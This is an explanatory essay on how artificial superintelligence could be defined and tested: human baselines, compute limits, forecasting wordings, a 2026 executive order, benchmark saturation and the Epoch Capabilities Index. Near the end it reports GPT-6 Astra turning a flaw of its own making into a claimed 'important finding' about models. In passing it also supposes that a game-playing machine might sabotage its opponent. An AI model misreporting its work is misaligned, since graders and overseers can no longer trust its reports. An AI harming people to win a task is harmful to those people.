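# Defining superintelligence by the limits of available compute, and why the definition is hard to test

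## What the definition says, and the terms it uses

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system far more capable than humans across virtually all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to planning a business. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades mostly philosophers and a few computer scientists discussed it. The term now also appears in draft treaties and forecasting contests, where someone eventually has to decide whether a particular system qualifies, and "far more capable" is a vague standard for that decision.

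A stricter definition has two parts. The human part requires the system to be far more capable than any human baseline fixed in advance. A human baseline is a specified group of people to compare the system with, together with their number, time, tools and organisation, such as one grandmaster with a chess clock or five hundred chemists with a laboratory and a year. The compute part requires the system to also come close to the best performance that the available compute allows. Compute is the number of elementary computing operations, such as multiplying two numbers, used to train or run a system.

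For a task with a numerical score, let V(p) be the score of the system p, let h be the score of the human baseline, and let B(C), the compute limit, be the best score that any program could reach with C operations. The human part of the definition requires V(p) ≥ h + m, for some large margin m. The compute part requires B(C) − V(p) ≤ ε, for some small ε, and this difference is called the gap to the limit. The definition doesn't give values for m or ε, so anyone who applies it has to choose both.

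Each part of the definition excludes systems that the other would admit. A system that outperforms every research institute on Earth passes the human part, but it fails the compute part if a better program on the same machines would do far better still. A well-written program on a pocket calculator may pass the compute part by adding numbers about as fast as its chip permits, but it fails the human part, and nobody would call it superintelligent. The definition also constrains the hardware, because no program can meet it on a compute budget C if B(C) is smaller than h + m.

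The human part of the definition comes from philosophy and from speculation about the future of AI, and the compute part comes from the theory of computation and of rational agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) comes close to joining the two. It defines ASI by comparison with large collectives of human experts, and it places an ideal agent that no computer can run at the far end of the same scale of intelligence. But that endpoint differs from B(C) because the ideal agent has no bound on its computation, and the paper does not require an ASI to come near it.

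### Good, Bostrom and the human part

The definition's comparison with humans comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* describes a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". His argument depends on the word "all", because designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities would also be better at designing machines, and could build a successor better than itself. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits him with the basic argument.

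Most later writers use the wording that the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered in 2014. He tentatively defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in ..." (quoted in Erler and Müller, *AI as IA*, 2025). He leaves open how the intellect works and whether it has conscious experience. He also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, and Erler and Müller give the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue doesn't meet the general definition because it can only play chess.

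The two wordings differ in ways that matter when judging a real system. Good compares the machine with single people, so a system that beat every living scientist one at a time but lost to a well-run laboratory would meet his definition. Bostrom's "humans" could mean the average person, the best person or everyone together. In a lecture on the dangers of AI, Wilks (2019) cites another of Bostrom's formulations, in which the comparison is with "the best current human minds" across many general domains, and adds that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Bostrom also replaces Good's "all" with "virtually all", a qualification that is unavoidable, as a children's game can show.

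### Why the definition needs the notion of "optimal"

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorts machine performance within a single domain into five levels in *Superintelligent*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital that he and others last updated in 2016.

| Step | Performance in the domain |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most people |
| Par-human | Roughly as good as most people, stronger in places and weaker in others |
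| Weakly superhuman | Usually beats everyone, and always beats most people |
| Strongly superhuman | Beats everyone by a wide margin |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better |

A companion entry, *relative ability*, has a longer version of the scale with examples from board games. In 1991, chess programs on home computers were about par-human against a strong amateur. In 2017, Go programs showed the first signs of being strongly superhuman by winning in ways that shocked the masters. Checkers programs have been optimal since 2007.

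In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking a grid of nine squares, and each tries to get three in a row. If both play perfectly, the game is a draw, and most people can learn perfect play in an afternoon. A competent human therefore never loses. In the notation above, h equals B(C) for any computer big enough to play the game, so no system can score h + m for any positive m. A definition that required performance far above human level in *every* domain would exclude every possible system, even a perfect one.

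"Virtually all" avoids this result but doesn't name the exceptions, so the same phrase could be used to excuse a system that was poor at chemistry. Yudkowsky instead requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, across all cognitive domains. This exempts a system from beating people only at tasks where nothing could beat them. Tic-tac-toe is an extreme case, but many tasks have low limits on performance. No human or machine can predict fair coin flips correctly more than half the time in the long run. As *relative ability* argues, ruling out strongly superhuman performance in a domain requires knowing the limit of performance there.

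How much room there is for improvement at the top also depends on what counts as part of the task. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe can't be improved within the rules, but Yudkowsky points out that a machine trying hard to win a real game, with its opponent in the room, might sabotage the opponent.

Yudkowsky's "optimal" is an absolute standard that doesn't account for how much compute the performance takes, whereas the compute part of the two-part definition sets a standard relative to the available compute, C. The difference hardly matters in tic-tac-toe, which has only 765 essentially different positions, few enough for any modern computer to work through. Chess also has a perfect way to play, since it is a finite game, but no machine can perform nearly enough operations to find it by checking every line, so a chess program can only play about as well as its available compute permits.

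The steps are also less clearly ordered than the table suggests. *Relative ability* describes a system whose play astonishes human masters but which occasionally makes a move they can see is wrong. Its results are strongly superhuman, yet human advice would improve its play. Whether such a system is "far more capable" than people depends on whether one judges it by its average play or its worst moves.

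### What the system spends, and what people score

Developers use training compute once, to build a model from data, and the model uses running compute every time it answers a question. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. A phrase like "the available compute" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of the two it covers, and how much of each.

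Running compute is easy to overlook and can be enormous. OpenAI's o3, a model from late 2024, scored 87.5% on a set of 100 puzzles on which the average online worker scores about 64%. As *superhuman isn't well specified* explains, o3 reached this seemingly superhuman score by attempting each puzzle 1,024 times and choosing among the answers. The whole set took 5.7 billion tokens (the words and word-pieces a language model produces), or roughly 56,000 per attempt. A person could solve the puzzles for about $5 each. The essay concludes that "superhuman" needs a measure of effort as well as one of strength. The compute part of the definition provides something similar, because it compares a score with the best score achievable with the same amount of compute.

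The puzzle set is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The workers' 64% is a baseline only for those workers under those conditions. Experts with time and motivation would presumably score higher, giving a different baseline. A claim that a system has "passed human level" on a benchmark therefore means little unless we know who took the test.

### Turning the words into a procedure

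Operationalising a definition means turning it into a procedure whose outcome observers can agree on. Two attempts from 2025 take very different approaches, and neither preserves the definition's full meaning.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that defines ASI as any AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This states the drafters' fear clearly, but it is useless as a test because the only direct demonstration is the event the treaty exists to prevent. The treaty therefore uses a quantity that inspectors can count. It prohibits training runs above a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP), and it presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. Inspectors could agree on the count,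 but it measures an input, and better algorithms can get more ability out of the same number of operations.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) measures performance directly. To reach its superintelligence level, a system must, among other things, beat ensembles of human experts in every family of tasks on a test battery. For each family, the test divides the system's average lead over the experts by the standard error of that lead. A result of 2 or more, for instance, could count as a pass. Anybody with the data would get the same answer, but the test does not measure whether the system is "far" better than the experts. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so any consistent lead, however small, will pass if the family has enough tasks. Suppose the system leads by one point on average, and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation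 of ten points. The system would fail with 25 tasks in the family, where the result is 0.5, but pass with 400, where the result is 2.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against testing skills one at a time, because the space of possible skills is effectively unbounded and the testing would never end. It also objects that human baselines tie the evaluation to the tasks that humans happen to do. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to a new task instead. But a random sample can stand in for testing every skill. If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random from a pool, one can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in that pool. Choosing the pool is harder, because there is no agreed list of "all cognitive tasks" to sample. Measuring speed of adaptation does not avoid this problem, because somebody still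 has to choose the new tasks.

### Why forecasters care

Forecasters face these problems sooner than most people. A question about when superintelligence will arrive is worth asking only if an observer can later settle it, and forecasters need to know beforehand what the observer will look for.

In a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He was clearly wrong, even without a careful definition, because the machines of 2000 fell far short on any reading of his words. Vagueness becomes a problem when a machine is close to the threshold, where different readings give different answers and people most want to know whether it qualifies.

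Small differences in wording may affect forecasts of how soon superintelligence will follow artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI of roughly human breadth). On the forecasting site Metaculus, Matthew Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long after an early, weak form of AGI the first "superintelligent oracle", a system that only answers questions, would appear. A user named casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked the same about the first "superintelligent AI". In late October 2025, the pooled forecasts were 22.4 months for the oracle and 32.6 months for the AI. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because 240 people had answered one question and 332 the other, and an oracle may really be easier to build.

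Neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" has a fixed meaning. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, 2026) reports that the meaning of AGI has shifted since the days when only technical papers used the term. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the US standards agency last revised in September 2026, uses the phrase for the agency's AI work in general, from basic research to testing and guidelines. A forecasting question that depended on whether an official body had announced "super intelligence" would therefore get a misleading answer.

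### Meaningful, finite, checkable

People who argue over whether superintelligence is well defined are often arguing about different questions. One is whether the definition is meaningful, which requires that once somebody has specified the tasks, the baseline, the margin and the budget, its terms fix an answer for every possible system, even if nobody knows that answer. Another is whether the threshold is finite, so that some definite level of performance, reached with some definite amount of compute, would be enough. A threshold that rose every time people acquired better tools would be meaningful but might rise forever. A finite threshold can also be very high. Yudkowsky compares it to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still too hot for a flame-retardant suit to help.

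A quantity can be definite even if nobody can check it. The number of grains of sand on the world's beaches at noon today is definite and finite, but nobody will ever count them. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe can be checked, because a computer can go through the game's 765 positions and confirm that a program never errs. The best performance that a given compute budget allows in drug design or running a company may be just as definite, but there is no such list of positions to go through.

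## Far above which humans?

In "any human baseline fixed in advance", "any" can mean one baseline of somebody's choosing, as in "pick any card", or every baseline, as in "faster than any runner alive". A finite test can settle a claim about one chosen baseline, but a claim about every baseline is much harder to establish, and no system could satisfy the broadest reading of it.

### One baseline or every baseline

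Suppose that, before seeing the system, a committee chooses as its baseline b ten professional translators with a week, ordinary dictionaries and a fixed set of documents. If h(b) is the translators' score, the claim V(p) ≥ h(b) + m compares two measurable numbers. The committee may disagree about how to mark the translations, but it will be able to determine whether the claim holds.

Suppose somebody claims that V(p) ≥ h(b) + m for *every* b. One counterexample would refute this, but no number of successful comparisons would prove it, because a sceptic can always propose another baseline, such as eleven translators, or ten with a month. Random sampling helps less here than it does with tasks, because a random sample of baselines would contain mostly ordinary ones, and the claim is most likely to fail against the rare strong ones.

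Ordering the baselines by strength reduces the number of tests needed. If extra people, time or tools never make a well-run group worse, since it can leave them unused, then a system that beats a hundred translators working for a month doesn't need to be tested against ten working for a week. Beating the strongest baseline would establish the whole claim, but nobody can test a system against eight billion people working in perfect coordination for a century, and the same people would be a stronger baseline if they had two centuries.

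Tools are a bigger problem than time. The word "any" allows a baseline of people who have a copy of the system itself. Those people can hand in the system's answers unchanged, so h(b) is at least V(p), and the system can't beat them by any positive margin. If "any" covers people with every possible tool, the human part of the definition contradicts itself, and even a perfect machine would fail it. "Fixed in advance" excludes this case only if it means before anyone builds the system, not just before the test.

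### What the order of the words changes

"For every baseline, some system will one day be far above it" is a weaker claim than "some system will one day be far above every baseline". Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Steady progress could make the first claim true forever, because each year's systems might beat the baselines that people set the year before, while people with the newest tools kept catching up. The second claim is true only if there is a single system that nobody ever catches up with.

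Bostrom's wording also leaves unclear whether a system must be better than each individual at virtually all tasks, or better than the best person at each of those tasks. If there were 100 tasks and 100 specialists, each the best in the world at a different task and poor at the other 99, a system that came second at every task would meet only the first requirement. It would beat each specialist at 99 of the 100 tasks, but at every task one specialist would beat it.

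If a definition requires success at every task, a machine qualifies only when its weakest skill reaches the threshold, and by then its other skills may be far ahead. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, made this point about the phrase "human-level". The first machine at least as good as a person at every human skill would be much better at many of them, and might look "very super-human". The looser phrase "competitive with a human" is too easy to satisfy. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and AI Impacts observes that a microscope might be superhuman in that sense.

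### From the best person to a whole research field

The best-known scale of AI performance is "Levels of AGI", a grid of performance against generality that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the levels, which run from no AI at Level 0 to superhuman AI at Level 5. Level 4 requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 5 requires a system to outperform 100% of humans.

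Deep Blue is at Level 4 on the narrow side of the grid, even though it beat the world chess champion. This placement is defensible because Deep Blue won the six-game match by only one point, which is weak evidence that it outperformed all humans.

But a percentile is a rank, so it doesn't measure the "far" in "far more capable". A system slightly better than the best living chemist would outperform 100% of humans, and so would one so capable that chemistry departments were no longer needed. Level 5, like Good's definition, also compares the system only with individual people. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), provides a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. The taxonomy helps with choosing tasks, but a standard of matching people doesn't specify how far a superintelligence must exceed them.

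Genewein and colleagues start from Level 5 but replace the individual with the best group humanity could field for the task, whether that is one person or a team of ideal size. Leaving the size open is sensible because bigger groups often do worse. In 1999, Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote.

To give a sense of scale, they ask the reader to assume a system that, at a minimum, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. The system should also need no more than about a tenth of the time. For example, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, while the system would have at most about one calendar year.

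This specifies everything that a human baseline needs. It also partly defines "far", because observers can measure a tenfold difference in time even when it is hard to judge which of two answers is better. Genewein and colleagues use the figures to illustrate how high their standard is, and don't propose running the comparison.

### Why the technology stops in 2010

People become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, so a threshold defined by what people can do keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could reach ASI level on any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues reject this as contrary to the spirit of the term, and the 2010 date is meant to rule it out.

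The 2010 technology cutoff works only together with the ten-year limit, because the imagined experts could invent new technology along the way. Ten years probably wouldn't be enough for them to build an ASI, since the whole world started from 2010 technology and had no ASI by 2020. A single-minded group might have moved faster than the world did, but probably not fast enough to build one by then. With a century, they might have time to build an ASI, so the loophole would return.

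A human baseline with frozen technology becomes more outdated every year. A system could far outperform the experts of 2010 and still add little to a present-day institute that has good AI tools of its own. In that case, "far above humans" would mean far above people without those tools.

Nobody could run the comparison directly either. It would take a decade, and today's experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010. Historical records can sometimes replace the experiment. Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2026 proof that a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can break down in finite time. Mathematicians had worked on such questions for decades, so their lack of a proof gives a rough human baseline without a new experiment. But they weren't a coordinated team working on that one problem, and one success is weak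 evidence about "virtually all tasks". A fair record would also have to include the problems that AI systems had tried and failed to solve.

### Could people still add anything?

In the same report, Genewein and colleagues consider a definition that doesn't depend on a fixed date. A system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans, a condition they call "human obsolescence". If V(p) is the system's score alone and V(p + b) is its score when working with the group b, then V(p + b) − V(p) should be very small.

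People who have a copy of the system were the worst case for "any baseline", but here they are the right comparison, and the test is how much they improve on the system. A reduced version would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give some tasks to the system alone and similar ones to the system with a team of specialists, then compare the results.

Genewein and colleagues reject this alternative because it sets the bar higher than their main definition, possibly much higher. People might still be able to improve the results of AI systems that are already well past the threshold for superintelligence. Board-game programs that outplay human masters but would still benefit from their advice show how this could happen.

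Their other reason concerns the name. Even if people could add no cognitive work to a system, they would still be needed to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile, so they would be far from obsolete. This is an objection to how readers might interpret the definition, and a less dramatic name would mostly answer it. The objection that the definition sets the bar too high is stronger, since a term that excludes systems able to outwork entire research fields would be of little use to anyone preparing for such systems.

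### The wordings that forecasters use

Forecasters tend to give up some of the definition's meaning to make it easier to apply. Metaculus has defined early forms of AGI as sets of specific tests. One set includes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and a 75th-percentile score on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A more demanding set requires a robot to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari. These are odd proxies for general intelligence, but people could agree on whether a system had passed.

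The Metaculus question by casens on superintelligent AI uses much broader wording. A system qualifies if it can perform any task as well as top humans, or can learn or invent the ability in less than seven days with ordinary access to the internet and computing resources. This brings back "any", now applied to tasks, so a judge could refute a claim with one failure but never fully confirm it. The wording also omits "far", since a system only has to match the best people.

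*Clarifying and predicting AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the human baseline by how much time the experts get. It argues that a "1-year AGI" would have to beat people at basically everything, because even longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, almost always divide into pieces that don't require knowledge of the whole. If so, the ten years in Genewein and colleagues' baseline add less difficulty than they seem to, and most of the difficulty comes from the number of experts. Still, according to the essay, understanding the whole often helps people, and some projects may not divide so neatly.

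The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sometimes uses an employer's choice as its measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. This measure doesn't require anyone to score code, but an outsider would have trouble verifying a choice that the company never faces.

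In the project's forecasting model of December 2025, an ASI's lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 on some test and the best human scores 80, an ASI needs 140. This definition specifies how far above humans an ASI must be, but the threshold depends on the choice of scale. The same performances measured in minutes saved or games won could give a different ratio, and no one could score 140 on a test that stops at 100.

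*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The figure has no unit, although it looks more exact than the AI Futures Project's "twice".

The most carefully specified wording comes from a forecast about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

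A footnote in the same article describes the threshold as "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is higher than the 90th percentile, so a forecaster who had the footnote in mind should have given a later date.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts' middle range ran from 2039 to 2065. Because these years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, an expert with exactly these median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%, half of the 80%.

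More than half of the panel must also agree that AGI exists, so the criteria only guide a vote. The institute has also relied on human judgement before. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, describes its 2022 tournament of 169 forecasters, in which one question about AGI depended on Bostrom's judgement. A majority vote depends less on one person's idiosyncrasies, though panel members may still disagree about what "90% of tasks" means in accountancy.

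Wording alone can't explain the differences between forecasts. In late October 2025, the Metaculus forecasts put weakly general AI in September 2027 and, by implication, superintelligent AI in roughly mid-2030. The institute's experts put their AGI two decades later, although its definition is less demanding in most respects. Anyone who held both views would expect machines to match the best people at every task long before they beat good professionals at most tasks. The institute's conditions on price and commercial sale could explain some delay, but hardly twenty years, so most of the gap must come from who was forecasting.

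### One system, seven verdicts

A hypothetical system is on public sale and costs three times as much as the human labour it replaces. On 95% of non-physical tasks it slightly outperforms the best human specialist, scoring 84 where the specialist scores 80 and the median professional scores 50. On the other 5%, which are spread evenly across occupations, it does no better than an average professional, even after a month of practice. On projects large enough to occupy a research field for a decade, it makes slower progress than the field would.

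| Wording | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 of "Levels of AGI" | Pass, if 95% of tasks is general enough | It beats the best individual on those tasks |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Fail | It loses to a research field |
| "Human obsolescence" | Fail | Specialists would improve its results on the weak tasks |
| Superintelligent AI, casens | Fail | It can't master the weak tasks within seven days |
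| ASI, AI Futures Project | Fail | It scores 84 and needs 140 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Pass, if most of the panel agrees | It clears 90% of tasks in every occupation at an acceptable price |
| "Super Intelligence", US executive order | Pass | It is an AI system |

Small changes to the system would alter some of these verdicts. If the seller doubled the price, the system would no longer be an AGI by the institute's wording, even though its abilities would be unchanged. It would also fail that wording if the weak 5% of tasks all belonged to one occupation, such as diplomacy, and made up more than a tenth of that occupation's work. If the system could learn to do those tasks at top human level within a week, it would satisfy the Metaculus wording while remaining only slightly better than the best specialists.

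Of these wordings, the threshold from Genewein and colleagues is closest to the human part of the definition, because it sets a demanding baseline and requires a clear margin above it. It is also among the hardest to apply. The institute's wording is much easier to apply, but it would include systems that many people would hesitate to call superintelligent.

### The US government's usage

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their public communications, reports and other non-statutory documents. Giella reports that the order takes its definition from the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing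 real or virtual environments". It includes no human baseline or margin, so a system has no threshold to cross, and the verdict in the table's last row would be the same for a spam filter.

The order's stated reasons concern today's frontier systems, meaning the most advanced ones, which according to the order "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". That may be a good reason to give frontier systems a new name, but the definition also applies the name to everything else.

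The order's legal effect is limited for now. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley dated 2 October 2026, says that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until someone amends them. The order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the deadline as 60 days, which ran to late November. A new definition could add a threshold, though the order doesn't require one.

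Other American officials have kept the older meanings. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would call a system "SI" only if it was a frontier language model close to, or past, "the high bar of super intelligence", but he didn't specify the bar.

The difference could matter in legislation. Giella also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence. If a ban used the executive order's definition of "Super Intelligence", it would cover every AI system in the country, including spam filters.

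## What a test can show about a system better than its testers

Whatever the wording of the definition, someone has to score the system, usually a person. To show that a system is far above people, a test has to distinguish between systems that are all well above the human baseline. Most benchmarks stop distinguishing between systems at around the level where this becomes necessary.

### Scores near 100%

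No system can score more than 100% on a benchmark, and some already score at or near that. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. A far more capable model would get almost the same scores. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate like this within one to three years.

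When scores are near the maximum, luck can hide real differences between models. A model that gets one question in 200 wrong on average has a 37% chance of a perfect score on a 200-question test, while a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes has a 90% chance. Both will score 100% about a third of the time.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. Suppose 30 of the answers in a 1,000-question key are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A higher score is a bad sign, because it requires wrong answers that happen to match the key. A system that scores 98% must have given at least ten of these, perhaps because it had memorised them. Benchmarks also have other defects. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Epoch's latest reviews had verified one benchmark and found three flawed, while four came with too little information for a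 verdict.

Testers can respond with harder questions for as long as they can think of some. Mantell and Stewart describe a benchmark based on Slay the Spire, a strategy card game. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its games at the base difficulty, so a better player could barely score higher. At the hardest difficulty it wins 17%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20%, and top human players win an estimated 85%. The game's rules determine whether a player has won, so nobody has to judge the quality of the moves.

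Most paid work has to be judged by people. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. That is a large improvement, but the index doesn't measure how much better an agent's work is than the professional's. An agent that scored 100% would have shown that it at least matches professionals, but it could be slightly better than them or far better.

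Up to a point, evaluators could estimate how far a system surpasses them, because people can often recognise work they couldn't have produced. Most diners can tell a good chef from a mediocre one. But a casual chess player asked to rank two grandmasters' moves would be guessing, and would probably favour the move with the more persuasive explanation.

### Answers that anyone can check

The judge's ability matters much less when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, while confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. The difference becomes enormous for numbers with hundreds of digits. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, goes through a proof line by line, so mathematicians can rely on the result before they understand the idea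 behind it. They still need to read the statement carefully to make sure it's the theorem they wanted.

Tasks like these let people certify work beyond their own ability. Success on them is the best available evidence that a system has passed some human baseline, provided people had seriously tried the same problems. But such tasks are a small and unusual part of "virtually all cognitive tasks".

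Observers can in principle check forecasts by waiting to see what happens, but they need a great many forecasts to distinguish two good forecasters. Suppose each of a series of unrelated events has a 75% chance of happening, and a machine says 75% every time while the best human says 70%. If the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), the machine's average lead is 0.0025 per event, while luck makes the lead vary with a standard deviation of about 0.043. The machine would need about 1,200 events before its expected lead reached two standard errors. Collecting that many outcomes would take a long time if the questions were about wars or elections in the 2030s.

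Strategy is even harder to test, because a company that follows a machine's plan never finds out what its own plan would have achieved. If profits rise, the cause may be a rise in the whole market. Companies can run experiments on small, repeated decisions, such as prices in different shops, but not on a one-off decision that affects the whole company, such as a merger with a rival.

### One scale from 41 benchmarks

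The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to keep measuring AI capability after individual benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, and estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that have taken several of them. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale.

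Let A be a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty, and s the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The formula that Epoch AI uses is then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. In a made-up example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 140.

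| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not taken | 140 |
| Y | 82% | 18% | 155 |
| Z | Not taken | 50% | 170 |

Model Y took both tests, so its scores let us compare them. Its 82% puts it 15 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and its 18% puts it 15 points below the difficulty of the hard one, so the benchmarks are 30 points apart. X and Z took different benchmarks and each scored 50%, so they are also 30 points apart. The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and gives a range of plausible values for each model.

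A benchmark's slope determines how soon it stops being informative. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the benchmarks in the index, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. By the formula, a model at 169 should score about 99.3% on ARC-AGI, and a model 14 points higher, at 183, about 99.96%. The best models have gained 14 points per year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a year of progress would hardly show on ARC-AGI. The index would still show the full gain because it includes harder benchmarks.

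### What the index leaves undefined

Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. The percentage by which one score exceeds another is meaningless because it depends on the values Epoch chose for the reference models. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had 169 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166, a lead of about 2%. If Epoch had assigned 0 and 100 to the same reference models, the scores would have been 195 and 180, a lead of about 8%.

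Differences on the scale are more meaningful than ratios, because a gap that is twice as large as another stays twice as large whatever zero point and unit Epoch chooses. In principle, this suits definitions like the AI Futures Project's, which compares two gaps. But the size of the gaps depends on the assumption that scores follow this S-shaped curve. Another family of curves could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others without changing the models' order.

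The index also has no human baseline, since it uses only the scores of AI models. The formula lets capability rise without limit as the expected score approaches 100%, so no value of A marks the best possible performance. The calculation also doesn't use any information about compute, so a model with 169 points would have the same score whether it was close to the best its hardware allows or very far below it.

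The scale is also less open-ended than it looks, because it can measure more capable AI systems only while people can still write tests that those systems fail. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as removing credit for guessing. A system that scored above 90% on everything would get no ECI until somebody produced harder benchmarks.

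An overall score also leaves out differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts Astra at 166 overall and Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Astra's overall score here is three points lower than in the October figures, which shows how much the scores can change as Epoch updates its data. The intervals are also wide. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

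### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, researchers gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would have, and one attempt at each task without human help. Graders then compared the results with a rubric listing what Epoch expects from an employee's work.

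The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. One of Astra's mistakes shows why grading such work takes expertise. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader who didn't know how such experiments work might have accepted that finding.

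In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the ECI.

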